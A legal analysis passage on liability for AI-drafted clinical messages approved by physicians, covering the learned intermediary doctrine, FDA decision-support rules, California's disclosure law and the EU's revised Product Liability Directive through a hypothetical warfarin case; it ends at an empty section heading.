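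The court considered the doctrine outdated now that manufacturers sell to the public, according to InsureReinsure's *West Virginia Rejects the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2007). The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* objects that advertising to patients was not at issue in the case. In 2016 the state legislature overrode the decision and adopted the doctrine by statute.

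In a concurring opinion, Justice Maynard (2007) imagined a patient who sues both a small-town doctor and the maker of a heavily advertised drug. The doctrine would remove the manufacturer from the lawsuit and leave the doctor as a defendant. A professional who approves an AI draft could make the same complaint if the integrator were removed, and could add that the software, unlike a drug, wrote the advice.

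### Proof of causation after *Himes*

*Himes* concerned how a patient proves that a better warning would have prevented her injury. Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. She said her doctor had warned her only of short-term memory loss, and that the treatment caused permanent brain damage and amnesia. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the therapy even if Somatics, which made the device, had told him of those risks. A federal trial judge ruled against her for that reason.

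In June 2024, answering a question from the federal appeals court, California's Supreme Court unanimously held that state law does not require proof that the doctor would have decided differently. A patient can instead show that her physician would have relayed the stronger warning to her and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even if the physician still recommended it. The justices chose an objective test because an injured patient's own account of what she would have done is prone to hindsight bias. Boranian notes that the duty to warn is still owed to the physician, and complains that plaintiffs are already trying to stretch the ruling.

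The patient in the warfarin case probably would not need *Himes*. She would argue that if the screen had shown "medication list not included", her physician would have opened the chart and sent a different answer. *Himes* might give her a second argument in California if a court treated the tool like a medical device. She would argue that if the physician had passed the notice on, a prudent patient on warfarin would have mentioned the warfarin before taking any ibuprofen. This argument needs more evidence than the first because physicians do not normally forward software notices to patients.

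The integrator would again reply that a hurried physician would have ignored the notice. Somatics similarly argued that Himes's doctor had never read anything it sent him, and Groban expressly left open whether that would defeat a patient's claim. The argument is weaker for software because the integrator can put a notice beside the button that sends the reply, while Sterling had to rely on doctors to look at a card.

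### Whether the approver is "learned" about an AI draft

The physician learned in training that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but she also needs to know which facts the software doesn't pass to the model, and her training didn't cover that.

Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that the doctrine wrongly assumes that the clinician is better placed than the developer to detect errors in fluent AI text. Xu imagines an 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function. An AI system recommends the full dose of apixaban, another drug that slows clotting, and cites a guideline that does not exist. The physician approves the dose and the patient bleeds severely. This example is less convincing than the argument because a cardiologist could discover the error by checking the dose, without tracing the false citation. The drug's prescribing information calls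 for half that dose if a patient meets two of three criteria for age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three. The missing medication list supports Xu's argument better because a physician could not tell from the draft that anything was missing.

The integrator has a stronger case when it points to the clinician's knowledge of the patient. As *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes, much of the work of making AI safe falls to the clinician in the room, who presumably knows the patient. Even a physician covering for a colleague can open the chart. But a drug company relies on prescribers because it cannot examine each patient, whereas the integrator's software runs inside the system that holds the patient's medication list and could check the list before drafting anything.

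Passing on the warning also works differently. When prescribing a drug, a physician describes its risks and the patient decides whether to accept them, but a physician reviewing a draft is supposed to remove the error, and the patient may not know that AI was involved. The usual reasons for directing manufacturers' warnings to physicians instead of patients also have little force here. The software composes the message that the patient will read, so the integrator can easily reach her. She needs no medical training to understand "This answer does not take your other medicines into account", and she knows that she takes warfarin.

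Patients would soon ignore a warning attached to every reply, and a physician's advice should not need a disclaimer. Mello and two colleagues proposed a framework for deciding when hospitals should tell patients about AI. *Consent All the Way Down* criticises the framework for treating human review as a reliable safeguard while listing reasons why it is not. For an AI draft, the first remedy should be a better notice to the physician. Warning patients directly makes more sense if the integrator has reason to believe that physicians are not really reviewing the drafts, which is also when section 6(d) would require a direct warning.

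### What an adequate warning would contain

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to be adequate. Physicians already know this, so the integrator would gain little by repeating it. The notice also doesn't help physicians tell a risky draft from a safe one. In *Cornish*, the judges expected the manufacturer to tell doctors about the side effect and its symptoms, so that they knew what to look for. The equivalent for a drafting tool is a description of the errors it tends to make and when it makes them.

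The most useful item would be a list, on each draft, of relevant data that the model did not receive. Error rates would also help if the integrator reported them separately for drug questions, test results and other tasks, and explained how it counted errors. A single overall rate could hide a serious weakness if most messages were about appointments. Physicians should also know whether the tool tends to leave facts out or to answer when it should ask a question. Error rates would not replace the list, however, because a physician who reads that 3% of drug answers contain a serious error still doesn't know which ones, and cannot investigate every answer as if it were wrong.

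The integrator might give this information to the hospital rather than to physicians. Section 6(d) allows warnings to "other" health-care providers who can reduce the risk, and a hospital that can add the medication list to the prompt seems to qualify. But if the hospital cannot change the setting, only the physician can act on the warning. A technical manual that stays with the informatics department would not help her, just as Sterling's product card did not help Cornish's doctors.

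Software also changes more than a drug does. A drug's label may change as researchers learn about side effects, but the tablets remain chemically the same. After Emory's drafting tool moved to a new model in April 2026, a physician's experience with the old version was a poor guide to the new one. Hospitals also configure the same product differently, so one label could not accurately describe the tool at both Emory and Ohio State. But unlike a drug company, the integrator can update the warning on every physician's screen on the day the software changes.

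Congress has considered a bill that would reward this kind of disclosure. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make developers immune from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional" uses their AI to serve a client. Its definition of a developer includes companies that sell AI under their own brand, so it could cover OpenAI and Epic. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its answers, and give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office says that this is not blanket immunity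 and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

The bill goes much further than the learned intermediary doctrine, because its immunity would cover design-defect claims as well as failures to warn. The exceptions include recklessness, wilful misconduct and fraud. Developers would have 30 days to update their documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure mode, so a patient injured in the second week might have no claim against them even if the documents were out of date. She would still have a promising argument if her physician approved drafts unread, because the bill defines a learned professional as someone who exercises independent judgement when using AI, and such a physician arguably does not.

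### AI behind the clinician and AI that advises patients

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) distinguishes AI that works behind a clinician from AI that advises patients. If software in the health record suggests a dose and a physician makes the decision, they write, the doctrine "may still" protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, there is no intermediary and the reason for that protection disappears. They consider it unsettled whether the patient's claim would then rest on strict product liability, negligence or something else.

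Many people already get health advice from chatbots. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medications because of it. In a separate study, ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a combination that can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Etkin and Joralemon therefore want physicians to ask patients whether they have consulted a chatbot. They base this duty on malpractice law because the learned intermediary doctrine concerns manufacturers' duties.

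Formally, the warfarin draft reached the patient through a clinician. If she had put her question to ChatGPT and received the same answer, OpenAI could not have argued that a physician stood between it and the patient. The clinician's few seconds of approval may have protected her little more than having no physician involved, yet they could give the companies a defence. Xu would look at how the system works in practice and increase the developer's liability as meaningful human review declines. One of Xu's examples is a clinic where a chatbot assesses patients' risk of suicide and staff accept 99% of its "low-risk" ratings. The acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of poor review, because staff should accept nearly all the ratings if nearly all are correct.

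### The case for and against extending the doctrine

No court appears to have applied the doctrine to AI drafting software, and Etkin and Joralemon cite no ruling that applies it to AI of any kind. The law firm Winston & Strawn argues in *A New Intermediary* (2025) that the doctrine must expand to cover physicians who work with AI. It focuses on drug manufacturers, which it thinks should keep their defence when AI helps a physician choose a treatment. It also suggests that the same reasoning might apply to AI acting alone, in which case a drug company could perhaps meet its duty by warning the AI.

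A better argument for the integrator is that the physician can usually make the best use of a warning, and that the doctrine would give integrators the definite task of telling clinicians what the tool cannot do.

The opposing argument is that a physician cannot act as an intermediary for a system she cannot check. *Beyond Automation* considers the doctrine a useful analogy that fits less well when proper oversight depends on technical arrangements outside the clinician's control. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that if courts rely on physicians' expertise and FDA oversight, more patients will go without compensation for their injuries.

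One way to decide between these positions is to apply the test in section 6(d), which is whether the warning enabled the clinician to reduce the risk. If the integrator had displayed "medication list not included" beside the draft, the physician could have opened the chart, and a court could reasonably hold that the integrator owed the patient no further warning. A general reminder to review AI drafts would not have enabled her to reduce the risk. If that was the only warning, the integrator should lose on the warning claim even in a court that extended the doctrine to software.

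## Medical device rules and the role of human review

American medical device law has a test much like the one in section 6(d). Software that recommends treatment to clinicians can be exempt from FDA regulation if clinicians can check the reasons for each recommendation themselves. A vendor that promises human review may therefore never have to show a regulator that its product works.

Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software alone can qualify, and regulators call it software as a medical device. The maker's intention, judged largely from its labels and advertising, usually matters more than what the program can do. A general-purpose chatbot does not become a device merely because people ask it medical questions.

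### The exemption for clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Congress removed some of it from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the four criteria. To qualify, the software must be:

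1. not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment;
2. intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
3. intended to support healthcare professionals, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
4. intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

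The independent-review criterion matters most for AI drafts. It concerns whether the software is meant to let physicians review its recommendations independently, so a program could meet it even if every physician approved those recommendations unread. Congress seems to have assumed that clinicians who can check a recommendation generally will, but the experiments with planted errors give good reason to doubt that.

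### What the FDA changed in 2022 and 2026

The FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets the criteria. The guidance doesn't bind companies or courts, but it shows when the agency is likely to act. The 2022 guidance was strict. According to the National Law Review, the final version withdrew the leniency that an earlier draft had offered to some software that failed the criteria. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that the agency considered software more likely to replace the clinician's judgement the more automated it was and the more urgent the decision. Software that produced a single diagnosis or treatment, or a risk score, therefore counted as a device.

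Critics said the FDA had invented conditions that were not in the statute. The critics included the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026. Software that offers only one recommendation can now go unregulated, even if it produces a risk score. Cooley gives the example of a program that estimates a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic information. Software is still a device if its recommendations need a prompt response, for instance within 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. They add that the new guidance never specifically mentions AI,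 although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

Cooley says that software with a single recommendation can now be "non-device", but the FDA's own slides refer to a policy of enforcement discretion for functions that give one clinically appropriate output. Under that policy, the product is still legally a device, but the agency chooses not to apply the rules. This puts a vendor in a weaker position than non-device status would, because the FDA can change the policy without Congress. An injured patient cannot sue to enforce the device rules, but her lawyer might tell the jury that the company had sold a device nobody had examined.

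The FDA's revised guidance still warns about automation bias and now discusses it under the independent-review criterion. Cooley objects that the agency's only support is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Cooley is right that the citation is weak, but the trials with radiologists and with physicians using ChatGPT have since found the same problem in medicine, which supports the FDA's concern. *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), from the blog DocNotes, agrees that clinicians should understand why software recommends something but predicts that the quality of the explanations will vary.

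DocNotes also lists drug interaction checks among the functions that can be exempt, so the integrator in the warfarin case could probably have added one to its drafting tool without asking the FDA for permission. It would therefore have trouble blaming regulation for leaving the check out.

### Classifying a scribe, a reply and a diagnosis

Some software falls outside device law because its purpose is administrative. The FDA does not typically regulate AI used for tasks such as scheduling and billing (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The Cures Act also exempts software for certain electronic records if, among other conditions, health professionals created or reviewed the records and the software is not intended to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment.

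Vendors of AI scribes can argue that their products only document what happened in the consultation. This is a reasonable description of a program that transcribes speech, but it is less convincing for one that decides which of the patient's remarks belong in the note. The Norwegian Directorate of Health, in an account of generative AI's risks, observes that a tool meant to summarise a consultation may produce a false diagnosis that nobody discussed. Such an error would not by itself make the scribe a medical device, because it does not change what the maker intended the scribe to do. A feature added to propose diagnoses the clinician had not mentioned would have to satisfy the four criteria.

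A drafted reply is harder to classify. A reply that confirms an appointment is administrative, but the warfarin draft told a patient she could take a drug. The integrator would say its tool saves typing and the medical advice is the physician's. If the FDA treated the draft as a recommendation to the physician, the tool would probably fail the independent-review criterion, because the physician saw a finished answer with no reasons and no list of the facts behind it. The 2022 guidance recommended that software alert the clinician to missing or corrupted input data, and the line "medication list not included" would have done so.

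The draft is also written to the patient, while the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's other digital health policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers. The integrator would answer that no patient sees the draft until a professional approves it. That answer is sound if the professional reads the draft, but rather weak if the software lets her approve 50 drafts at once.

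Suppose a program reads a patient's chart and drafts a diagnosis of bacterial sinusitis with a prescription for amoxicillin. In 2022 the FDA would probably have considered it a device because it gave only one answer. Since January 2026 the FDA might not regulate it if only one answer was clinically appropriate and the physician could see what that answer was based on. It would still be a device if it analysed a scan of the sinuses or dealt with emergencies such as sepsis or stroke.

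These distinctions can produce odd results. One faulty draft in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis. Software sold to find such emergencies in patients' messages would probably be a device, because the condition needs treatment within hours. Software sold to draft friendly replies might not be a device, even though it could miss the same emergency and reassure the parents.

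### What regulation does to the patient's lawsuit

Preemption is the rule that federal law can block a claim under state law. Congress has barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. The Supreme Court has treated a jury's verdict as such a requirement, so a device maker can sometimes defeat a lawsuit by showing that the FDA approved its product. The success of this defense depends mainly on how closely the agency reviewed the product.

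*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The FDA had granted the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that federal law preempted Riegel's claims of negligence and strict liability. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law provides a remedy for the same violation.

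*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) reached the opposite result. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and the Court allowed her claims to go ahead. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker only as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The Court noted that this kind of review took the agency an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval, and that it examined equivalence rather than safety.

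Most AI devices have reached the market through clearance, so their makers can seldom rely on *Riegel*. A drafting tool that is not a device gets no device preemption. The patient in the warfarin case therefore keeps all her state claims against the integrator, but they may be harder to prove, partly because no regulator has seen the integrator's test results. Device makers must also report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but the maker of an exempt tool does not have to. In *Lowe*, one customer's earlier complaint put the vendor on notice of the danger. Without a public reporting system, a patient's lawyer might never learn that another hospital had complained.

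The exemption can also hurt a vendor's case in court. If the integrator relied on it, the patient's lawyer could ask where on the screen the physician could have found the basis for the advice about ibuprofen. The integrator could avoid the question by calling its tool administrative, but not if its salespeople had promoted the tool's clinical judgement.

Physicians who want stricter regulation of AI have a reason to care which regulatory route the FDA uses. If the agency ever gave drafting tools premarket approval, *Riegel* could remove the vendor from many lawsuits. Preemption protects the device's maker, so the physician and the hospital would remain as defendants.

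### The FDA's discussion paper and the responses

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency had authorised more than 1,000 devices with AI by then, but most did not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper proposes to judge the risk of each function by what the software does, on a scale from supplying information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output.

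A drafted reply would presumably rank low for independence, because a person has to send it. An error in the reply could cause anything from a missed appointment to a fatal bleed. The framework would be more realistic if the FDA also considered how often people catch the software's errors, since software whose drafts physicians approve in seconds is more independent than the formal workflow suggests.

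The paper does not settle whether drafting tools are devices. Covington calls this a critical threshold question for many developers, and notes that the FDA acknowledges some or all current uses of generative AI in healthcare may lie outside its focus. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that accompanies the paper, says it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

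The FDA's approach to general-purpose models resembles the component-parts rule in product liability. The maker of the finished device must evaluate it, regardless of who trained the model inside. A developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily file information about its model for device makers to cite, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA also asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in a model they do not control. Emory faced this problem when an upgrade filled its drafts with precautionary advice.

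The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, the American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. In its liability policy, adopted in November, the association warns of AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or outdated diagnoses when the physician may be unable to verify the inputs, Bettelheim reports. This is close to the warfarin case, and it challenges the assumption behind the independent-review criterion, because a physician cannot review the basis of a recommendation without knowing what information went into it.

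Other groups representing providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports their argument that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. That is true of testing the model and the software around it, but less true of settings that a hospital has changed.

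Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed took a similar position after an FDA advisory meeting in late 2024, while the American College of Radiology argued that the agency's pathways needed updating. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part assessment of risk but asks the agency not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition.

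AdvaMed's point about burdens is reasonable for a tool that reschedules appointments. But monitoring after release is probably the only way to notice that an update has made a drafting tool worse, and hospitals already keep many of the necessary logs. The argument may not matter for most AI drafts, because the FDA cannot impose monitoring on software that is not a device.

### Federal transparency rules for health records

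A different part of the federal health department certifies electronic health records. Its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required developers of certified systems to give users up to 31 standard items of information about each predictive AI tool they supplied, including its intended use, known risks and test results. This requirement took effect in January 2025. The rule defined predictive AI broadly enough to include a language model that supports clinical decisions, though a vendor could argue that drafting replies is clerical work and therefore not covered.

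In December 2025 the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of HTI-5, a wider deregulation of health-record software. The proposal would leave disclosure largely to contracts between hospitals and vendors. A model card describing Epic's drafting tool in general could have helped the hospital's informatics staff ask about missing data before they switched the tool on, but it would not have told the physician that this particular draft lacked a medication list.

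### Rule 11 in Europe and British guidance on scribes

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. Software that needs this assessment can also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

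Software remains subject to Rule 11 even if a clinician can review its recommendation. But the rule applies only to software with a medical purpose, so European vendors also have a reason to describe their products as administrative. If the warfarin tool counted as a device, its makers would need outside assessment in Europe even if a physician approved every word. European manufacturers have complained about the cost and delay of these assessments, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would move some software into lower classes.

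According to NHS England's April 2025 guidance, an AI scribe that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to qualify as a medical device, while one that only transcribes may not. Under the guidance, NHS organisations should use summarising products only if they have at least class I status with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British device regulator. This status can require relatively little proof, because the manufacturer of ordinary class I software declares for itself that the product meets the rules and then registers it. The supplier and the organisation that adopts the scribe must also each prepare a clinical safety assessment under NHS standards.

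A British practice can therefore buy a registered AI scribe that no independent body has tested. The safety assessments are useful because they require someone to write down what could go wrong before the scribe is used with patients. They do not change NHS England's position that the user or the practice is liable.

### California's disclosure law

Human review can also remove the duty to tell patients that AI generated a message. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' practices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

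The exception makes sense if the provider really reviews the draft, because a patient who receives her physician's considered advice gains little from knowing that AI wrote the first version. But the law does not say how carefully the provider must read it. In the warfarin case, the physician would say that she had reviewed the reply, so the patient would get neither a careful check nor a warning that AI had written it. A hospital would have a much weaker claim to the exception if its logs showed that physicians were sending replies without opening them.

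### Ben Green's objection and the case for exemptions

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, criticised this way of regulating in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The policies may also do harm, because they make a flawed tool look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who operate it. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using the algorithm at all and then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

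Green was writing about governments, whose algorithms can help decide who goes to jail or loses benefits. The argument needs some adjustment for medicine, because a physician usually has more expertise and more freedom to disagree than a clerk who processes benefit claims. Still, the independent-review exemption has the weakness Green describes. A vendor can qualify by showing that review is possible, without showing that physicians catch the product's mistakes.

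There is a good case for some exemption. Physicians have always consulted textbooks, dosage tables and colleagues without the FDA's approval, and much decision support does the same job faster. Premarket review is expensive, and small companies might not be able to afford it. It could also delay a simple improvement, such as adding the medication list to a prompt. If hospitals could not offer approved drafting tools, some clinicians would probably paste patients' questions into consumer chatbots, with less protection for privacy and no logs. Unaided professionals make mistakes too, so keeping a tool off the market does not make patients safe.

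These arguments support exempting tools whose recommendations clinicians can realistically check, such as a dosage calculator that displays its formula and the patient's weight. They are weaker for a fluent draft that doesn't show what information the model was given. The FDA or Congress could keep the exemption for such drafts but require the vendor to show which data are missing and to run a trial in which clinicians review drafts with planted errors at their normal pace. The experiment by Biro and colleagues suggests that a small trial can reveal a serious problem at far less cost than premarket approval.

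## The European Union's liability and oversight rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), better known as the revised Product Liability Directive, expressly counts software as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it through the cloud. A patient who brings a product claim over a drafting tool therefore does not have to persuade the court that the tool is a product, as an American patient must. The directive treats AI companies as manufacturers, and an injured person does not have to show that the company was careless.

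The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. A correction changed the date from December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, whose definition of a product did not mention software. An update that substantially modifies a hospital's existing drafting tool could still bring it under the new rules, because the modified software counts as a new product.

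### Wrong advice and faulty software

The new directive still excludes information. Its recitals, the explanations that precede the binding articles of an EU law, give the content of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled similarly in *Krone* (2021), after an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

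The integrator in the warfarin case would compare its draft to that column. The patient would reply, as she might in an American court, that the software did not give the model her medication list. The recitals support her because they distinguish information from software that causes damage "through its execution". They also make a manufacturer responsible for a product's harmful behaviour if the manufacturer designed it to be able to behave unexpectedly. That principle would help her if the model had received the list and still given bad advice, though courts have yet to decide how far it extends to written text.

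### Who counts as a manufacturer

The integrator is the manufacturer of the drafting tool, and the model is a component. Under the directive, the model's developer can be liable alongside the integrator if the model was defective and made the whole tool defective. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions. OpenAI would rely on this defence because the integrator's filter removed the medication list. The defence would be weaker if the patient could show that the model habitually answers drug questions without prompting for the patient's other medications.

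If both companies are liable, the patient can collect the whole sum from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as Epic is, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds a drafting tool for its own use, even with public money, or if it substantially modifies another company's tool outside that company's control and then puts it into service. Merely using a tool does not make the hospital a manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what counts as a substantial modification. Where they don't, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

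If a European hospital rewrote its prompts as Emory did, and the integrator had authorised such changes, they would remain within the integrator's control and the hospital would not become a manufacturer. The hospital probably would become one if it broke the integrator's terms and set the tool to answer patients overnight with nobody reviewing the replies, because that changes the tool's purpose and increases the danger. It could then escape liability as a manufacturer by proving that the injury came from a part of the product its change had not affected.

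The physician does not become a manufacturer by approving a draft. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the similar example of a tax adviser who prepares client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser supplies no product but is still liable under existing law for mistakes in the letters.

### What makes a drafting tool defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, so the patient need not prove, as she would in many American courts, that a better design was available, though she could point to one as evidence. A safer version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so the integrator could start sending medication lists without conceding a defect.

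Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by attaching a warning to it, so the integrator has little defense in having told physicians to review every draft. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as the mistakes machine operators make when their concentration lapses. A physician with dozens of messages left to answer is prone to similar lapses.

The integrator's best reply is that courts must also consider a product's intended users, and that it sold the tool to trained physicians who can open a chart, not to the public. That is a good reason to expect physicians to recognise a dangerous dose, but it does not explain why the software hid that it had no medication list.

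### The kinds of damage covered

A person can claim under the directive for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, and damage to property other than the defective product and property used only for work. The patient in the warfarin case could recover her medical expenses and lost earnings, as well as compensation for pain and suffering if her country's law allows it.

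Pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage, does not by itself give anyone a claim under the directive. Neither do discrimination or breaches of privacy. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money.

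This exclusion matters most outside medicine. A client who loses a lawsuit because an AI-drafted brief cited invented cases has usually lost only money. The client could sue the lawyer under national law but not the vendor under the directive. A person wrongly detained because of an AI-drafted police report could claim under the directive only for damage it covers, such as medically certified psychological injury.

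### Disclosure and the burden of proof

The patient must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. The companies hold much of the evidence, so the directive lets her ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present complicated evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. The company can ask for relevant evidence from her too.

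In the warfarin case, the claimant would request the prompt, the rule that classified her message as general, and the records of who chose that rule. The agreement that barred the Groningen researchers from publishing Epic's prompts would not prevent a court from ordering Epic to produce them. But the directive's disclosure rule applies only to the defendant, so if she sued only the integrator, national law would determine whether she could obtain the hospital's logs.

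The court would presume that the integrator's tool was defective if the integrator failed to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant showed that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Once she had established a defect, the court would presume that it caused her injury if the injury was of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Under the recitals, courts should judge this mainly from similar cases, and there may be few for a new kind of software.

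A broader presumption helps the patient in technically difficult cases. If she would still have excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works, as plaintiffs often had to in the American cases that Mello and Guha reviewed. In the warfarin case, this presumption would help her more against the model developer than against the integrator, because an expert can explain the integrator's filter fairly easily. The companies can rebut all of these presumptions.

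### Defences

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence when the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. If a new model made a drafting tool worse, as Emory found in one respect after its upgrade in April 2026, the integrator could not avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe.

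A manufacturer also has a defence if compliance with the law caused the defect, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was in the manufacturer's control. The integrator's own ignorance would not be enough for the second defence, and it could hardly use that defence for the missing medication list, because its engineers could have found the omission by reading their own filter. A developer might have a better chance with a previously unknown failure of a language model.

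The manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. A European court could still use the licence that helped HeartWise in Alabama to understand who did what, but the licence could not cap the patient's claim.

### The physician's mistake does not reduce the patient's claim

Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability to a person injured by its defective product is not reduced because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the injury. The 1985 directive already had this rule, but it matters more now that the law clearly covers software whose vendors depend on someone else to review its output.

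The physician in the warfarin case is a third party. Suppose the patient's losses are €40,000 and a court considers the physician 60% to blame. If the tool was defective and the defect helped cause the bleed, the integrator still owes the patient the full €40,000. It may then try to recover part of the money from the physician or the hospital, if national law permits, but the patient does not have to wait for the outcome.

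The recitals illustrate the rule with a hacker who exploits a security flaw in a product. If a deliberate attack does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, a physician's carelessness should not either. The patient's own negligence can reduce it, for instance if she took ibuprofen after her clinic had clearly told her never to. The fault of anyone she is responsible for can also reduce it, but that does not include her physician.

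The integrator would therefore focus on the conditions for liability. It might argue that the tool was not defective because, with a physician's review built in, it was as safe as the public can expect. The rule that foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration weakens that argument. The integrator might also argue that the physician was the only cause of the harm. As in an American court, this could succeed if she had seen the warfarin in the chart and sent the reply anyway.

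### Claims against the physician and the hospital

The directive leaves other national claims in place, so the patient can still sue her physician for malpractice or the hospital for negligence. These rules differ between countries. Sweden, for example, compensates many avoidable medical injuries through patient insurance, whether or not anyone was negligent.

National law can also make a hospital liable without fault for defective equipment. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a faulty heated mattress burned a boy during surgery at a French public hospital. The Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not prevent France from making the hospital pay, as long as people could still hold the manufacturer liable under the directive. A French patient might use the same principle against a public hospital whose drafting tool was defective, though software that drafts messages is quite different from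 a mattress used in surgery.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

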